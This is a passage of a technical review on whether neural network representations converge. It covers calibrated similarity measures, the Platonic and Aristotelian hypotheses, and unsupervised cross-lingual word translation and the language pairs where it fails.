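With 1,024 items, the chance level is 0.11 for 128 dimensions and 0.5 for 1,024 dimensions. The inflation is smaller for real embeddings, because most of their variance lies along relatively few directions. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is hardly affected, because its chance level does not depend on the number of dimensions.

Depth also inflates the scores, because Huh and colleagues kept the highest score among all pairings of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairings, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. If each unrelated pairing had a 1% chance of exceeding some score, independently of the others, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of the 144 exceeded it, and at least one of the 1,600 almost certainly would. The similarity between neighbouring layers weakens this effect but does not remove it.

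More capable language models tend to be wider and deeper, so CKA scores might rise with capability even without any convergence.

### Shuffling the pairs

The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose is to measure how high the score gets when the pairing is wrong. Take the embeddings of 1,024 pictures and their captions, shuffle the captions, and compute the score again. Each model's own geometry is the same as before, and only the correspondence between pictures and captions has gone. In their controlled experiments they repeated this 200 times. They then put the 200 shuffled scores and the real one in order, and took the value 95% of the way up as a threshold τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

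$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 becomes a calibrated score of 0.56 if the threshold is 0.10, but only 0.20 if it is 0.50. Two unrelated sets of embeddings get a positive calibrated score at most 5% of the time.

If the raw score is a maximum over layers, the calibration has to include the choice of layers. Each shuffle applies the same new order to every layer, and the maximum is recomputed. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best one would remove only part of the depth effect.

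This baseline represents two models with no relationship of any kind. A higher score means that the models agree about the items to some extent, but the agreement could still come from shared training data or similar architectures.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration method to Huh and colleagues' Wikipedia pictures and captions, using 17 vision models and 12 language models. They then checked how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on Procrustes distance. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

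Another test used a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of items that lie close together and takes account of how close they are. It showed no alignment after calibration. The models' representations seem to match in which items are near each other, but not in how near they are.

This led to the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks with different data, objectives and modalities converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The name refers to Aristotle's interest in relations among things. The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one because identical geometries always have identical neighbourhoods, but not the reverse. Koepke and colleagues think even the neighbourhood agreement is coarse. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that convergence on local, task-relevant structures would not justify conclusions about a unified structure of reality.

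Why would neighbourhoods converge and distances not? Gröger and colleagues leave this open, but Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest an answer. In their model, every item has a short list of attributes. A whale, for example, is an animal, large and marine. An embedding is a sum of directions, one per attribute, each weighted by its importance, plus noise:

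$$f(x)=A\,(z(x)\odot m(x))+\eta .$$

Here z marks which attributes the item has, m holds their weights, A holds the directions, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Only z is the same for all models. If the noise is small and the directions are nearly perpendicular, items that share many attributes will be close in every model. How close they are depends on the weights, which vary with the training data, the objective and the architecture.

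The noise should be larger for items that a model has rarely seen. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text encoders on common English words and found that the more frequent words aligned better. The pattern suggests that noise is proportional to one over the square root of frequency, so a word that occurs a hundredth as often would have ten times the noise. This matters for dissimilar corpora because a word can be common in one and rare in the other.

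They also dispute the explanation of the width effect. They argue that real embeddings are far from random, and that a wider model has room for directions that are closer to perpendicular, which makes its similarities more accurate. If so, some of the rise in CKA with width could be genuine. This objection applies more to the theory of the inflation than to the shuffling correction, which measures the baseline on the real embeddings and so does not assume they are random.

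### Whether calibration hides global agreement

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, treat each measure as a criterion that a pair of models passes or fails. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair that passes it also passes the other. The strongest is equality of all distances, followed by equality up to a common scale, agreement on the order of all distances, agreement on how each item ranks the others, and agreement on the sets of nearest neighbours. Some criteria are not comparable, so the order has branches. With suitable additions, it forms a mathematical lattice.

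Huh and colleagues' idealised derivation concerns the top of this lattice, but their main evidence lies near the bottom. Two models can pass one test and fail another, so the studies need not contradict each other.

Shi and colleagues prove that a change of training objective can be enough to separate the levels. In an idealised setting, two contrastive learners with different objectives learn the same relation among the same items. If D is a squared distance in one, the corresponding squared distance in the other approaches

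$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

where t is a constant. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The order is the same and so are all neighbours, but the largest is now only 1.6 times the smallest instead of four times. Real vision and language models differ in a messier way. Once Shi and colleagues had allowed for a change of scale and a constant offset, the best such distortion typically explained about 0.1% of the remaining discrepancy, or less. These models disagree about the order of distances too.

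Their main objection to Gröger and colleagues concerns the maximum over layers. After shuffling, the expected CKA of two layers is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_X r_Y}}{n-1},\qquad r=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the λ's are the variances along a layer's principal directions. The quantity r is an effective number of dimensions. It is 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Layers with a large r have a high baseline, and they are not necessarily the layers that match best. The calibration may then take the score from one pair of layers and the threshold from another.

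An invented example shows the consequence. The figures in brackets are the scores after shuffling.

| Language model | Best-matching layers | Layers with the highest baseline | Calibrated maximum | Best-matching layers calibrated alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.40 (0.10) | 0.35 (0.30) | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Larger | 0.45 (0.10) | 0.44 (0.40) | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The larger model aligns better, but its calibrated maximum is lower.

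Shi and colleagues found this pattern in some real model families. They computed the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models. Calibration changed this correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA. In the Pythia family, where the raw score grew faster than the baseline, the correlation stayed high (0.93 before and 0.89 after). When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families.

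This reopens the case for global convergence but doesn't establish it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Shi and colleagues had also predicted a drop for Pythia that did not occur. The trends are also sensitive to preprocessing. With Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, which clips extreme values, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours. Without the clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. If preprocessing can reverse even the nearest-neighbour trend, the Aristotelian hypothesis also has weaker support than the calibrated figures suggest.

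Two papers from November 2026 point to more agreement between models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that alignment still rises with capability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. However, vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than two models of the same kind. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, which would be global agreement.

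### Relations without distances

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a measure that is global but ignores exact distances.

It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. To bring distances back in, You and colleagues give each common neighbour or link a weight,

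$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log(D_X/D_Y)|}{\tau}\right),$$

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models, after each model's distances have been put on a common scale. In this formula τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1, and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

On the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, both neighbours and tree links agreed more than expected by chance in every pair, and the agreement generally grew with capability. Stricter distance tests reduced this agreement at almost the same rate on both scales. With τ = 0.1, the neighbour score kept 39.2% of its original value and the tree score 34.9%. With τ = 0.01, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Some loss is automatic, because a smaller τ penalises any mismatch more. The advantage of capable models also shrank, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that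 relations converge at both scales and that distances converge much less. They found the same pattern for video and text.

A minimum spanning tree reflects local as well as global structure because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If such a link were missing, adding it and removing a longer link from the resulting loop would shorten the tree. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. The other links, which join one cluster to another, also matched more often than by chance in nearly all pairs of models, so there is some agreement beyond the immediate neighbourhood. However, Shi and colleagues could not establish that these links match more often in larger models, which leaves little evidence so far that this agreement increases with capability.

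### Overlapping data

None of these corrections addresses the possibility that models agree because they learned from the same material. Many large language models train on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data cannot be obtained at this scale, and that separating the effect of shared data from the effect of a shared world is an open problem.

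Researchers can control how much training data two small models share. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of image classifiers, image generators and small language models. They varied the share of training examples common to both models in a pair from none to all, and held the architecture, task and amount of data fixed. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly every case.

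They also varied the task alone, using a purpose-built dataset in which every picture showed a coloured shape and a digit. Two models might train on identical pictures, with one learning to name the shape and the other the digit. In other pairs, the labels had one attribute in common, or all three. CKA again rose with the overlap, which supports Huh and colleagues' argument that common tasks make models' representations more similar. The association was strongest when both examples and tasks overlapped. On two of the image collections, however, classifiers with fewer classes in common were more similar on familiar test pictures.

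This is good evidence that overlap contributes to similarity. It doesn't show that overlap explains most of the similarity among large models, since Li and colleagues tested only small models and compared only models with the same architecture. Even the pairs with no examples in common drew on the same training distribution, so the experiment on examples did not test what happens when the sources differ.

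### Untrained networks can look alike

Architecture is the other ordinary cause of similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. It also measured untrained versions of 14 of them, with random weights. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for the trained ones. Their neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 against 0.435.

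A CKA of 0.6 between two language models is not by itself evidence that they have learned the same things. Usama and Chang go further. They attribute the similarity that remains after training to the models' common architecture and data statistics, and say that training drives the models apart.

Trained networks can agree less than untrained ones without their agreement being left over from initialization. An untrained network is a fixed random function of its input. Two such networks given the same texts will tend to place those with similar wording near each other, because similar inputs give similar outputs. Training can replace this superficial agreement with a different kind that scores lower. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) provides evidence that something like this occurs. Untrained vision networks of the same architecture shared on average 83% of their ten nearest neighbours, but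 the overlap between trained and untrained networks was close to zero. If training discards the initial neighbourhoods almost completely, the neighbours that trained models share can't simply be left over from the start.

The scores of untrained models also depend on what is compared. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) found 30 to 100 times more alignment among trained encoders than among randomly initialised ones. The explanation based on similar inputs doesn't apply to comparisons between vision and language models, since a picture and its caption share no wording. Usama and Chang also did not calibrate their scores by shuffling, although the models they compared have more dimensions than there were problems.

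They also found that similarity varied across layers and problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Similarity was also higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true for mathematics. They suggest that on hard problems the models spread their attention thinly over the whole text, which makes their internal states more alike. If so, models can be similar because they all fail to find anything specific in the text.

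Architecture also seems to matter after training. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three language models with the same general design had higher CKA with each other than with a fourth model of a different design, regardless of who trained them or on what data. However, the nearest-neighbour score did not separate the two groups, and four models is a very small sample.

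### When training distributions are pulled apart

These accounts are hard to tell apart when models learn from much the same web data, but their predictions differ when the training distributions differ. The table shows what each account implies for two capable models trained on dissimilar data and tested on items that both can handle.

| Source of agreement | Neighbours | Distances | Effect of larger models on the same data |
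|---|---|---|---|
| One representation of reality | Agree | Agree | More agreement on both |
| Shared neighbourhoods | Agree | Differ | More agreement on neighbours |
| Overlapping data | Agree less as overlap falls | Agree less as overlap falls | Little gain |
| Similar architecture | Agree if the designs match | Agree if the designs match | Little gain |
| Inflated scores | No agreement after calibration | No agreement after calibration | No gain after calibration |

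A rotation fitted on some items should also work for the rest if the distances between items match across the two models, but it may fit badly if only the neighbourhoods match. The attribute model of Bangachev and colleagues also predicts that items rare in either training set will be the first whose neighbours stop matching.

In an early test, described in *Unique Lives, Shared World* (2025), researchers trained each vision model on video of one person's life. Models trained on similar surroundings, such as two kitchens, aligned more with each other than with models trained on outdoor tours. The researchers nevertheless think all the models share a common foundation, which each kind of surroundings has modified. This fits a mixture of the views better than any one of them.

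The choice of test items can change whether models appear to converge. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules and materials. The models' embeddings had more similar local neighbourhoods on structures like those in their training data, but more similar global arrangements on unfamiliar structures. The global similarity arose because the embeddings of unfamiliar structures all carried nearly the same information, and the models' predictions for those structures were worse. A researcher who makes two training distributions less alike and then tests on items foreign to both could mistake this similarity for convergence.

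Distances can also differ when the training distributions are identical. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on separate samples from one source. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any sample size agreed closely on distances, or even on neighbours. With a penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. Before attributing a mismatch to dissimilar data, one therefore needs to know how well two runs on data from the same source would have matched.

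## Translating words without a dictionary, and where it breaks down

Comparing word vectors from two languages tests these predictions directly. The training texts have different authors and little vocabulary in common, so any agreement between the geometries has to come from what people write about and how they use words. If the agreement is close enough, one can build a bilingual dictionary by matching the vocabularies by geometry alone, which is called unsupervised dictionary induction. Researchers have tried it on hundreds of language pairs, and the share of correct translations ranges from over 80% to zero.

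### The assumption that languages are nearly isomorphic

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, plotted the English and Spanish vectors for the numbers one to five and for some animals. After they reduced the vectors to two dimensions and rotated the plots by hand, the two arrangements looked much alike. They reasoned that this was because all common languages share concepts grounded in the real world, for example that cats are animals and smaller than dogs.

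They then used this likeness for translation. They took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, looked up their translations, and fitted the linear map W that minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert Wx_i-z_i\rVert^2,$$

where x is a word's vector and z its translation's. To translate a new word, they applied W to its vector and chose the nearest word of the other language. With vectors from billions of words of news, the first choice was correct for 53% of English words translated into Spanish. This share is the precision at 1. It was only 10% from English to Vietnamese and 24% in the other direction, partly because Vietnamese offered many synonyms and only one counted as correct.

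These results required much less than a common geometry. The map could stretch and shear, and some of the best maps went from 800 dimensions to 200. The map was also fitted to 5,000 known word pairs.

Miceli Barone (2016), in *Towards cross-lingual distributed representations without parallel text trained with adversarial autoencoders*, proposed matching the word vectors of two languages without translated pairs. He argued that if people use the languages to convey similar information in similar contexts, the processes that produce the two sets of vectors should be "approximately isomorphic", and the texts alone should be enough to find the correspondence. He pointed to bilingual children, who can translate between their languages despite rarely hearing a sentence together with its translation.

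His own experiment gave weak support. It placed the English word "computer" on the Italian "computer" and "rain" near words for frost and storms, but it placed "France" among unrelated names. He left open whether better training would help or he had reached the limit of what text in separate languages can provide. He singled out languages from different families as the case to test.

### An adversarial map and its refinement

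A year later, Conneau, Lample and colleagues made the idea work in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017). They used 300-dimensional vectors from fastText, a word-vector method that also uses the letter sequences within words. The vectors were trained separately on each language's Wikipedia, and the researchers kept the 200,000 most frequent words in each language.

The first rough map comes from adversarial training, in which two learners have opposed objectives. One is the discriminator, a small neural network. It receives a vector and estimates the probability that this is a mapped source word, Wx, and not a real target word, y. Its training minimises

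$$\mathcal L_D=-\frac1n\sum_i\log P(\text{source}\mid Wx_i)-\frac1m\sum_j\log P(\text{target}\mid y_j).$$

The other learner is the map W, whose training minimises the same expression with the labels exchanged:

$$\mathcal L_W=-\frac1n\sum_i\log P(\text{target}\mid Wx_i)-\frac1m\sum_j\log P(\text{source}\mid y_j).$$

Only the first sum in the second formula depends on W, so W changes to make mapped source words harder to tell from target words. Training alternates between the two kinds of update and uses the 50,000 most frequent words of each language.

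No step compares a word with its translation, so the map depends entirely on the shapes of the two clouds of points, including where the points are dense or sparse. If a cloud looks nearly the same after several different rotations, it is hard to identify the right one, just as it is hard to tell which corner of an equilateral triangle is which.

After each update of W, a correction keeps it close to a rotation or reflection:

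$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta(WW^\top)W,\qquad \beta=0.01.$$

If W stretches some direction by a factor s, the correction changes the factor to 1.01s − 0.01s³. A stretch of 1.1 becomes 1.098, and repeated corrections bring it to 1. Because the corrections remove stretching, the method needs distances between words to match more closely across the two languages than Mikolov and colleagues' map required.

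Rare words have unreliable vectors, which make the rough map less accurate. The next step therefore uses only frequent words, and keeps a pair if each word is the other's nearest neighbour. These pairs serve as a provisional dictionary, and Procrustes alignment fits a new rotation to them. Repeating this process with the improved map usually gained Conneau and colleagues less than one percentage point.

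### Correcting for words that are near everything

In spaces with many dimensions, a few points, known as hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. A target word that is a hub will come out as the translation of many unrelated source words. The correction, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), subtracts from each similarity what is normal for the two words involved:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx,y)=2\cos(Wx,y)-r_T(Wx)-r_S(y).$$

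Here r_T(Wx) is the average cosine between the mapped source word and its ten nearest target words, and r_S(y) is the average cosine between the target word and its ten nearest mapped source words.

Suppose the mapped vector for "cat" has a cosine of 0.60 with the Italian "gatto" and 0.65 with a hub. Choosing the highest cosine would select the hub. Suppose also that the average cosine is 0.50 for "cat", 0.40 for "gatto" and 0.60 for the hub. Doubling each cosine and subtracting the two relevant averages gives "gatto" a score of 1.20 − 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.30 and the hub a score of 1.30 − 0.50 − 0.60 = 0.20, so the highest score now selects the correct translation.

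Conneau and colleagues also had to choose the best training run without a dictionary. They translated the 10,000 most frequent source words and averaged the cosine similarity between each word and its supposed translation. This average correlated with the true accuracy.

The table gives precision at 1, in per cent, for translation from English. The last column gives results for a Procrustes map fitted to a real dictionary of 5,000 source words, also with CSLS.

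| Target language | Adversarial map only | With refinement and CSLS | Map from a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 69.8 | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| French | 70.4 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| German | 63.1 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| Russian | 29.1 | 44.0 | 51.7 |
| Chinese | 18.5 | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| Esperanto | 13.5 | 28.2 | 29.3 |

A random guess among 200,000 words would almost never be right, so even the Chinese result is strong evidence of common structure. For Spanish, French and German, the method did slightly better than the dictionary. Conneau and colleagues suggest this is because refinement can draw on more word pairs than a dictionary of fixed size.

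The vectors were trained on favourable texts, though, because Wikipedias in different languages cover many of the same subjects in a similar style. English-Italian precision was 66.2% with Wikipedia vectors but 45.1% with older vectors from general web pages, and Conneau and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the texts.

The test dictionaries, which later studies reused, also have faults. Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019), in *Lost in Evaluation*, examined five languages and found that a quarter of the test data were proper nouns and that many correct translations were missing. Removing the proper nouns widened the gap between the two best systems from 3.4% to 17.2%. Small differences between methods on these dictionaries therefore mean little, but such faults can't explain a score near zero.

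### English with Finnish, Estonian and Greek

Conneau and colleagues' choice of languages may also have helped. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) pointed out in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* that most of these languages had similar grammar, and tested the method on six others.

The researchers classified languages by how they form words. In isolating languages such as Chinese, words hardly change form. Fusional languages such as Spanish have endings that express several things at once. Agglutinative languages such as Finnish string together endings that each express one thing, so the word "taloissani" means "in my houses". The English word "house" therefore corresponds to dozens of Finnish forms, each with its own vector.

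They also classified languages by where the grammatical marking goes. In "the man's house", English marks the dependent word, "man", but not the main word, "house". Dependent-marking languages mostly follow this pattern. Double-marking languages mark both words, and mixed-marking languages have no single pattern.

The vectors again came from fastText and Wikipedia, and each language pair had a test set of 1,500 translation pairs. The table gives precision at 1 as a percentage. The spectral difference in the last column measures how much the words' neighbour graphs differ.

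| Language pair | Marking (other than English) | Word formation (other than English) | No seeds | Identical words as seeds | Spectral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Spanish | dependent | fusional | 81.89 | 82.62 | 2.07 |
| English-Polish | dependent | fusional | 46.83 | 52.63 | 2.56 |
| English-Hungarian | dependent | agglutinative | 45.06 | 46.56 | 3.27 |
| English-Turkish | dependent | agglutinative | 32.71 | 39.22 | 3.14 |
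| English-Finnish | mixed | agglutinative | 0.09 | 28.01 | 7.33 |
| English-Greek | double | fusional | 0.07 | 42.96 | 5.01 |
| English-Estonian | mixed | agglutinative | 0.00 | 31.45 | 6.61 |
| Estonian-Finnish | mixed | agglutinative | 29.62 | 24.35 | 3.98 |

The scores from Spanish to Estonian drop suddenly after Turkish, from 32.71% to below 0.1%, or about one correct word in 1,500. For Finnish, precision was zero for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and for both frequent and rare words. For Hungarian, it varied by part of speech, with 53.28% for adjectives and 26.87% for nouns. A map that was roughly right but poor in places should have translated at least some kinds of Finnish word, so the uniform zero suggests that the whole map was wrong.

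### Starting from identically spelled words

To get the results with seeds, Søgaard and colleagues treated all words spelled the same in both languages as translations and went straight to the Procrustes step. No English pair failed. Greek rose from 0.07% to 42.96% even though it has its own alphabet, so its seeds were presumably items such as numbers and foreign names.

A single rotation can therefore translate more than a quarter of the Finnish and Estonian test words, which would be impossible if their geometries had nothing in common with that of English. But even with the seeds, both languages remain far below the 82.62% for Spanish. The English and Finnish spaces seem to match less well than the English and Spanish ones, and to be harder to match without seeds.

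The seeded scores may be somewhat too high. *Comparable Corpora (2025)* notes that many pairs in these dictionaries consist of the same word in both languages, and such a pair can be both a seed and a test item. Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge that their seeding gets this part of the vocabulary right "for free". The method without seeds has no such advantage, and it did worse on words spelled the same in both languages. In Spanish it got 45.94% of these right, against 62.42% of words with different spellings, probably because many of the identically spelled words are names and loan words.

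Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, matched each other at 29.62% without seeds, so neither set of vectors is useless. The problem arises when either is paired with English.

A shortage of Finnish text alone is unlikely to explain the failure. The original Finnish vectors were trained on 12 million words, compared with 363 million for Spanish. But when Søgaard and colleagues trained new Finnish vectors on 1.7 billion words, about as many as in the English Wikipedia, precision was still 0.0%. The data could still be at fault, because the larger corpus was a crawl of web pages, while the English vectors apparently still came from Wikipedia. In other tests by the same researchers, even English and Spanish failed when their texts came from different domains, so the larger corpus may have fixed the shortage but introduced a domain mismatch.

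### Testing for isomorphism

Søgaard and colleagues also tested the assumption itself. They built a graph for each language by linking words to their nearest neighbours, then checked whether the two graphs were isomorphic, meaning that they had the same pattern of links. The graphs were not isomorphic for the ten most frequent English words and their German translations, or for the ten most frequent nouns. Of ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one produced isomorphic graphs.

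Their test is too strict to support their conclusion that word vectors are not even approximately isomorphic across languages. Isomorphism is all or nothing, so a single differing link can break it, such as when "cat" is nearest to "dog" in one language and to "mouse" in the other. Nine out of ten English-Spanish samples failed the test, yet a rotation translates English into Spanish with a precision of about 82%. The test can also be too lenient, because two graphs may have the same pattern of links even when the words in corresponding places don't match in meaning.

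What matters for translation is how large the differences are. To measure this, Søgaard and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a set of numbers that summarises a graph's overall shape. The Laplacian is

$$L=D-A,$$

where A records which words are linked, and D records on its diagonal how many links each word has. Isomorphic graphs always have the same eigenvalues, although some graphs that are not isomorphic share them too. The spectral difference is

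$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\lambda_{1i}-\lambda_{2i})^2,$$

with the eigenvalues λ of both graphs in descending order. For each graph one counts how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to make up 90% of the total, and k is the smaller of the two counts.

For example, three words in a chain have the eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, and three words all linked to each other have 3, 3 and 0. Both graphs need two eigenvalues to reach 90%, so Δ = (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4.

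For each language pair, Søgaard and colleagues compared ten random graphs of ten words with the graphs of their translations. The three failed pairs have the three largest spectral differences (Δ). Across all eight pairs, the correlation between Δ and precision is −0.89, so pairs with less similar graphs tend to have lower precision. The correlation between Δ and the seeded scores is only about −0.69, so Δ tracks success without seeds more closely than success with them.

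Eight pairs are very few, and the relation turned out to be weaker on a larger sample. Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret is in the Spectra*, examined 556 language pairs and several ways of aligning them. The strength of the correlation between Søgaard and colleagues' measure and translation success was between 0.33 and 0.53. A simpler measure reached 0.53 to 0.76. It compares how widely the two clouds of vectors spread along their principal directions:

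$$\mathrm{SVG}=\sum_i\left(\log\sigma_i^{(1)}-\log\sigma_i^{(2)}\right)^2,$$

where the σ's are each language's singular values (the amounts of spread), from largest to smallest.

These correlations with success don't prove that a difference in shape causes failure. Another measure from Dubossarsky and colleagues divides each language's largest spread by its smallest spread that still seems meaningful, then averages the two languages' ratios. This never compares the two shapes, but its correlation with unsupervised success had a magnitude of 0.70 on the largest collection, which has 420 pairs. Some languages may have vectors that are hard to align with any partner.

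### A survey of 210 language pairs

*A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) introduced VecMap, which is more reliable than the method of Conneau and colleagues and needs no adversarial training. VecMap starts from each language's table of similarities between words. Matching two such tables directly would mean solving the quadratic assignment problem, so VecMap sorts the numbers in each row instead. The sorted row for the English "two" doesn't depend on the order of the other words, so if the geometries are alike, it should resemble the sorted row for the Italian "due".

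Only 0.52% of the English-Italian translations from this first guess were correct. VecMap then alternates between fitting a rotation to the current dictionary and building a new dictionary from the rotated vectors. At first it ignores a random 90% of the similarities in each round, so that early mistakes do not become permanent. The final precision for English-Italian averaged 48.13%.

VecMap also worked for English and Finnish, averaging 32.63% translation accuracy over ten runs, while the method of Conneau and colleagues never exceeded 1.62% on the same vectors. So at least one set of English and Finnish vectors had enough common structure to be matched without supervision.

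But VecMap also has limits. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, tested it on 15 languages from a wide range of families, translating from each language into the other 14, for a total of 210 directed pairs. The vectors came from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, and each pair had 2,000 test words. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the correct translation. A word contributes 1 if its translation comes first and 0.2 if it comes fifth.

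In 87 of the 210 pairs, or 41%, the score was at most 0.01 in all five runs. Every attempt to translate from Korean or Thai failed, as did ten of the 14 attempts from Basque, but only two from Catalan and two from Hebrew did.

Vulić and colleagues then replaced VecMap's first guess with 500 or 1,000 known word pairs and kept the rest of the procedure the same. None of the 210 language pairs failed, and the seeded version beat the unsupervised one every time. For Finnish to Korean, the score rose from 0.000 to 0.192 with 500 word pairs and 0.211 with 1,000. In *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019) also doubted that good alignments are always possible with so little supervision.

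Even with seeds, however, scores differed between languages. With 5,000 known pairs and the best procedure, the average score was 0.374 from Hungarian and 0.148 from Thai. Thai vectors seem to fit the others less well, even when finding the match is no longer the problem.

Scores sometimes depended heavily on the direction of translation. Without seeds, VecMap scored 0.200 from Georgian to Hungarian but only 0.027 from Hungarian to Georgian. Both directions use the same two spaces, so a difference between their geometries can't explain the gap. The test words differ, but with 5,000 seeds the scores were almost equal, at 0.326 and 0.332. *Cross-Domain Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Pretrained Language Models (2025)* reports a more extreme case for the method of Conneau and colleagues, which scored 0 from English to Chinese and between 18 and 20 from Chinese to English on medical, legal and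 financial texts.

### Which features of languages go with failure

In Søgaard and colleagues' experiment, word translation with English worked for all three of the added languages that are dependent-marking and failed for the other three. The number of grammatical cases is a worse guide than marking, since translation worked for Hungarian, which has more than ten cases, and failed for Greek, which has three. Word formation is also a worse guide, since translation worked for Turkish, which is agglutinative, and failed for Greek, which is fusional.

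If marking were irrelevant, the three failures among the six languages would fall on exactly these three by chance one time in 20. That is weak evidence, especially since Søgaard and colleagues considered several features and one could easily have fitted by luck. Estonian and Finnish are also so closely related that they hardly count as two independent cases. French has mixed marking too, yet it was among the best languages in the original study. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that its fairly simple word forms make up for the mixed marking.

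They report that the method has trouble pairing English with a language that is neither isolating nor dependent-marking. The larger survey used a different method and left out English, but its results don't suggest that isolating languages are easy. The table groups the survey's 87 failures by how the source language forms words. Hebrew, which changes the vowels inside its word roots, is the only language in its group.

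| Word formation | Source languages | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating | Indonesian, Thai | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| Agglutinative | Basque, Esperanto, Estonian, Finnish, Georgian, Hungarian, Korean, Turkish | 52 of 112 (46%) |
| Fusional | Bulgarian, Catalan, Lithuanian, Norwegian | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| Vowel changes in the root | Hebrew | 2 of 14 (14%) |

Sharing a type of word formation does not guarantee success either. Estonian and Turkish are both agglutinative, but the score from Estonian to Turkish was 0.002, compared with 0.291 from Norwegian, which is fusional.

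Vulić and colleagues offer the broader explanation that Korean, Thai and Basque are furthest from the rest of the sample in grammar and ancestry. This fits most of the results, but Basque paired with Catalan is an exception. Basque has no known relatives and its grammar is very unlike that of Catalan, yet the pair scored 0.254 and 0.258 in the two directions. Their speakers are near neighbours, and perhaps write about many of the same places, people and events. Dubossarsky and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On their largest collection, the correlation with unsupervised success had an absolute value of 0.62 for geographic distance, 0.41 for distance in the family tree and 0.38 for typological distance, which they computed from differences in syntax.

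So grammar may matter less than its prominence in the first study suggests, but these data aren't enough to tell. Isolating the effect of marking would require languages that differ in little else, and real languages differ in many ways at once. Finnish differs from Spanish in marking, word formation, number of cases and ancestry, and it also had a thirtieth as much text in the Wikipedia experiment. Greek has a different alphabet. Thai is written without spaces, so a program has to decide where its words begin and end.

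The 210 pairs in the survey provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 15 sets of vectors and each set appears in 28 pairs. A single unusual feature of the Korean vectors, whether from Korean grammar or from how someone prepared the text, could therefore cause 28 failures.

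## Whether the languages, the data or the search is at fault

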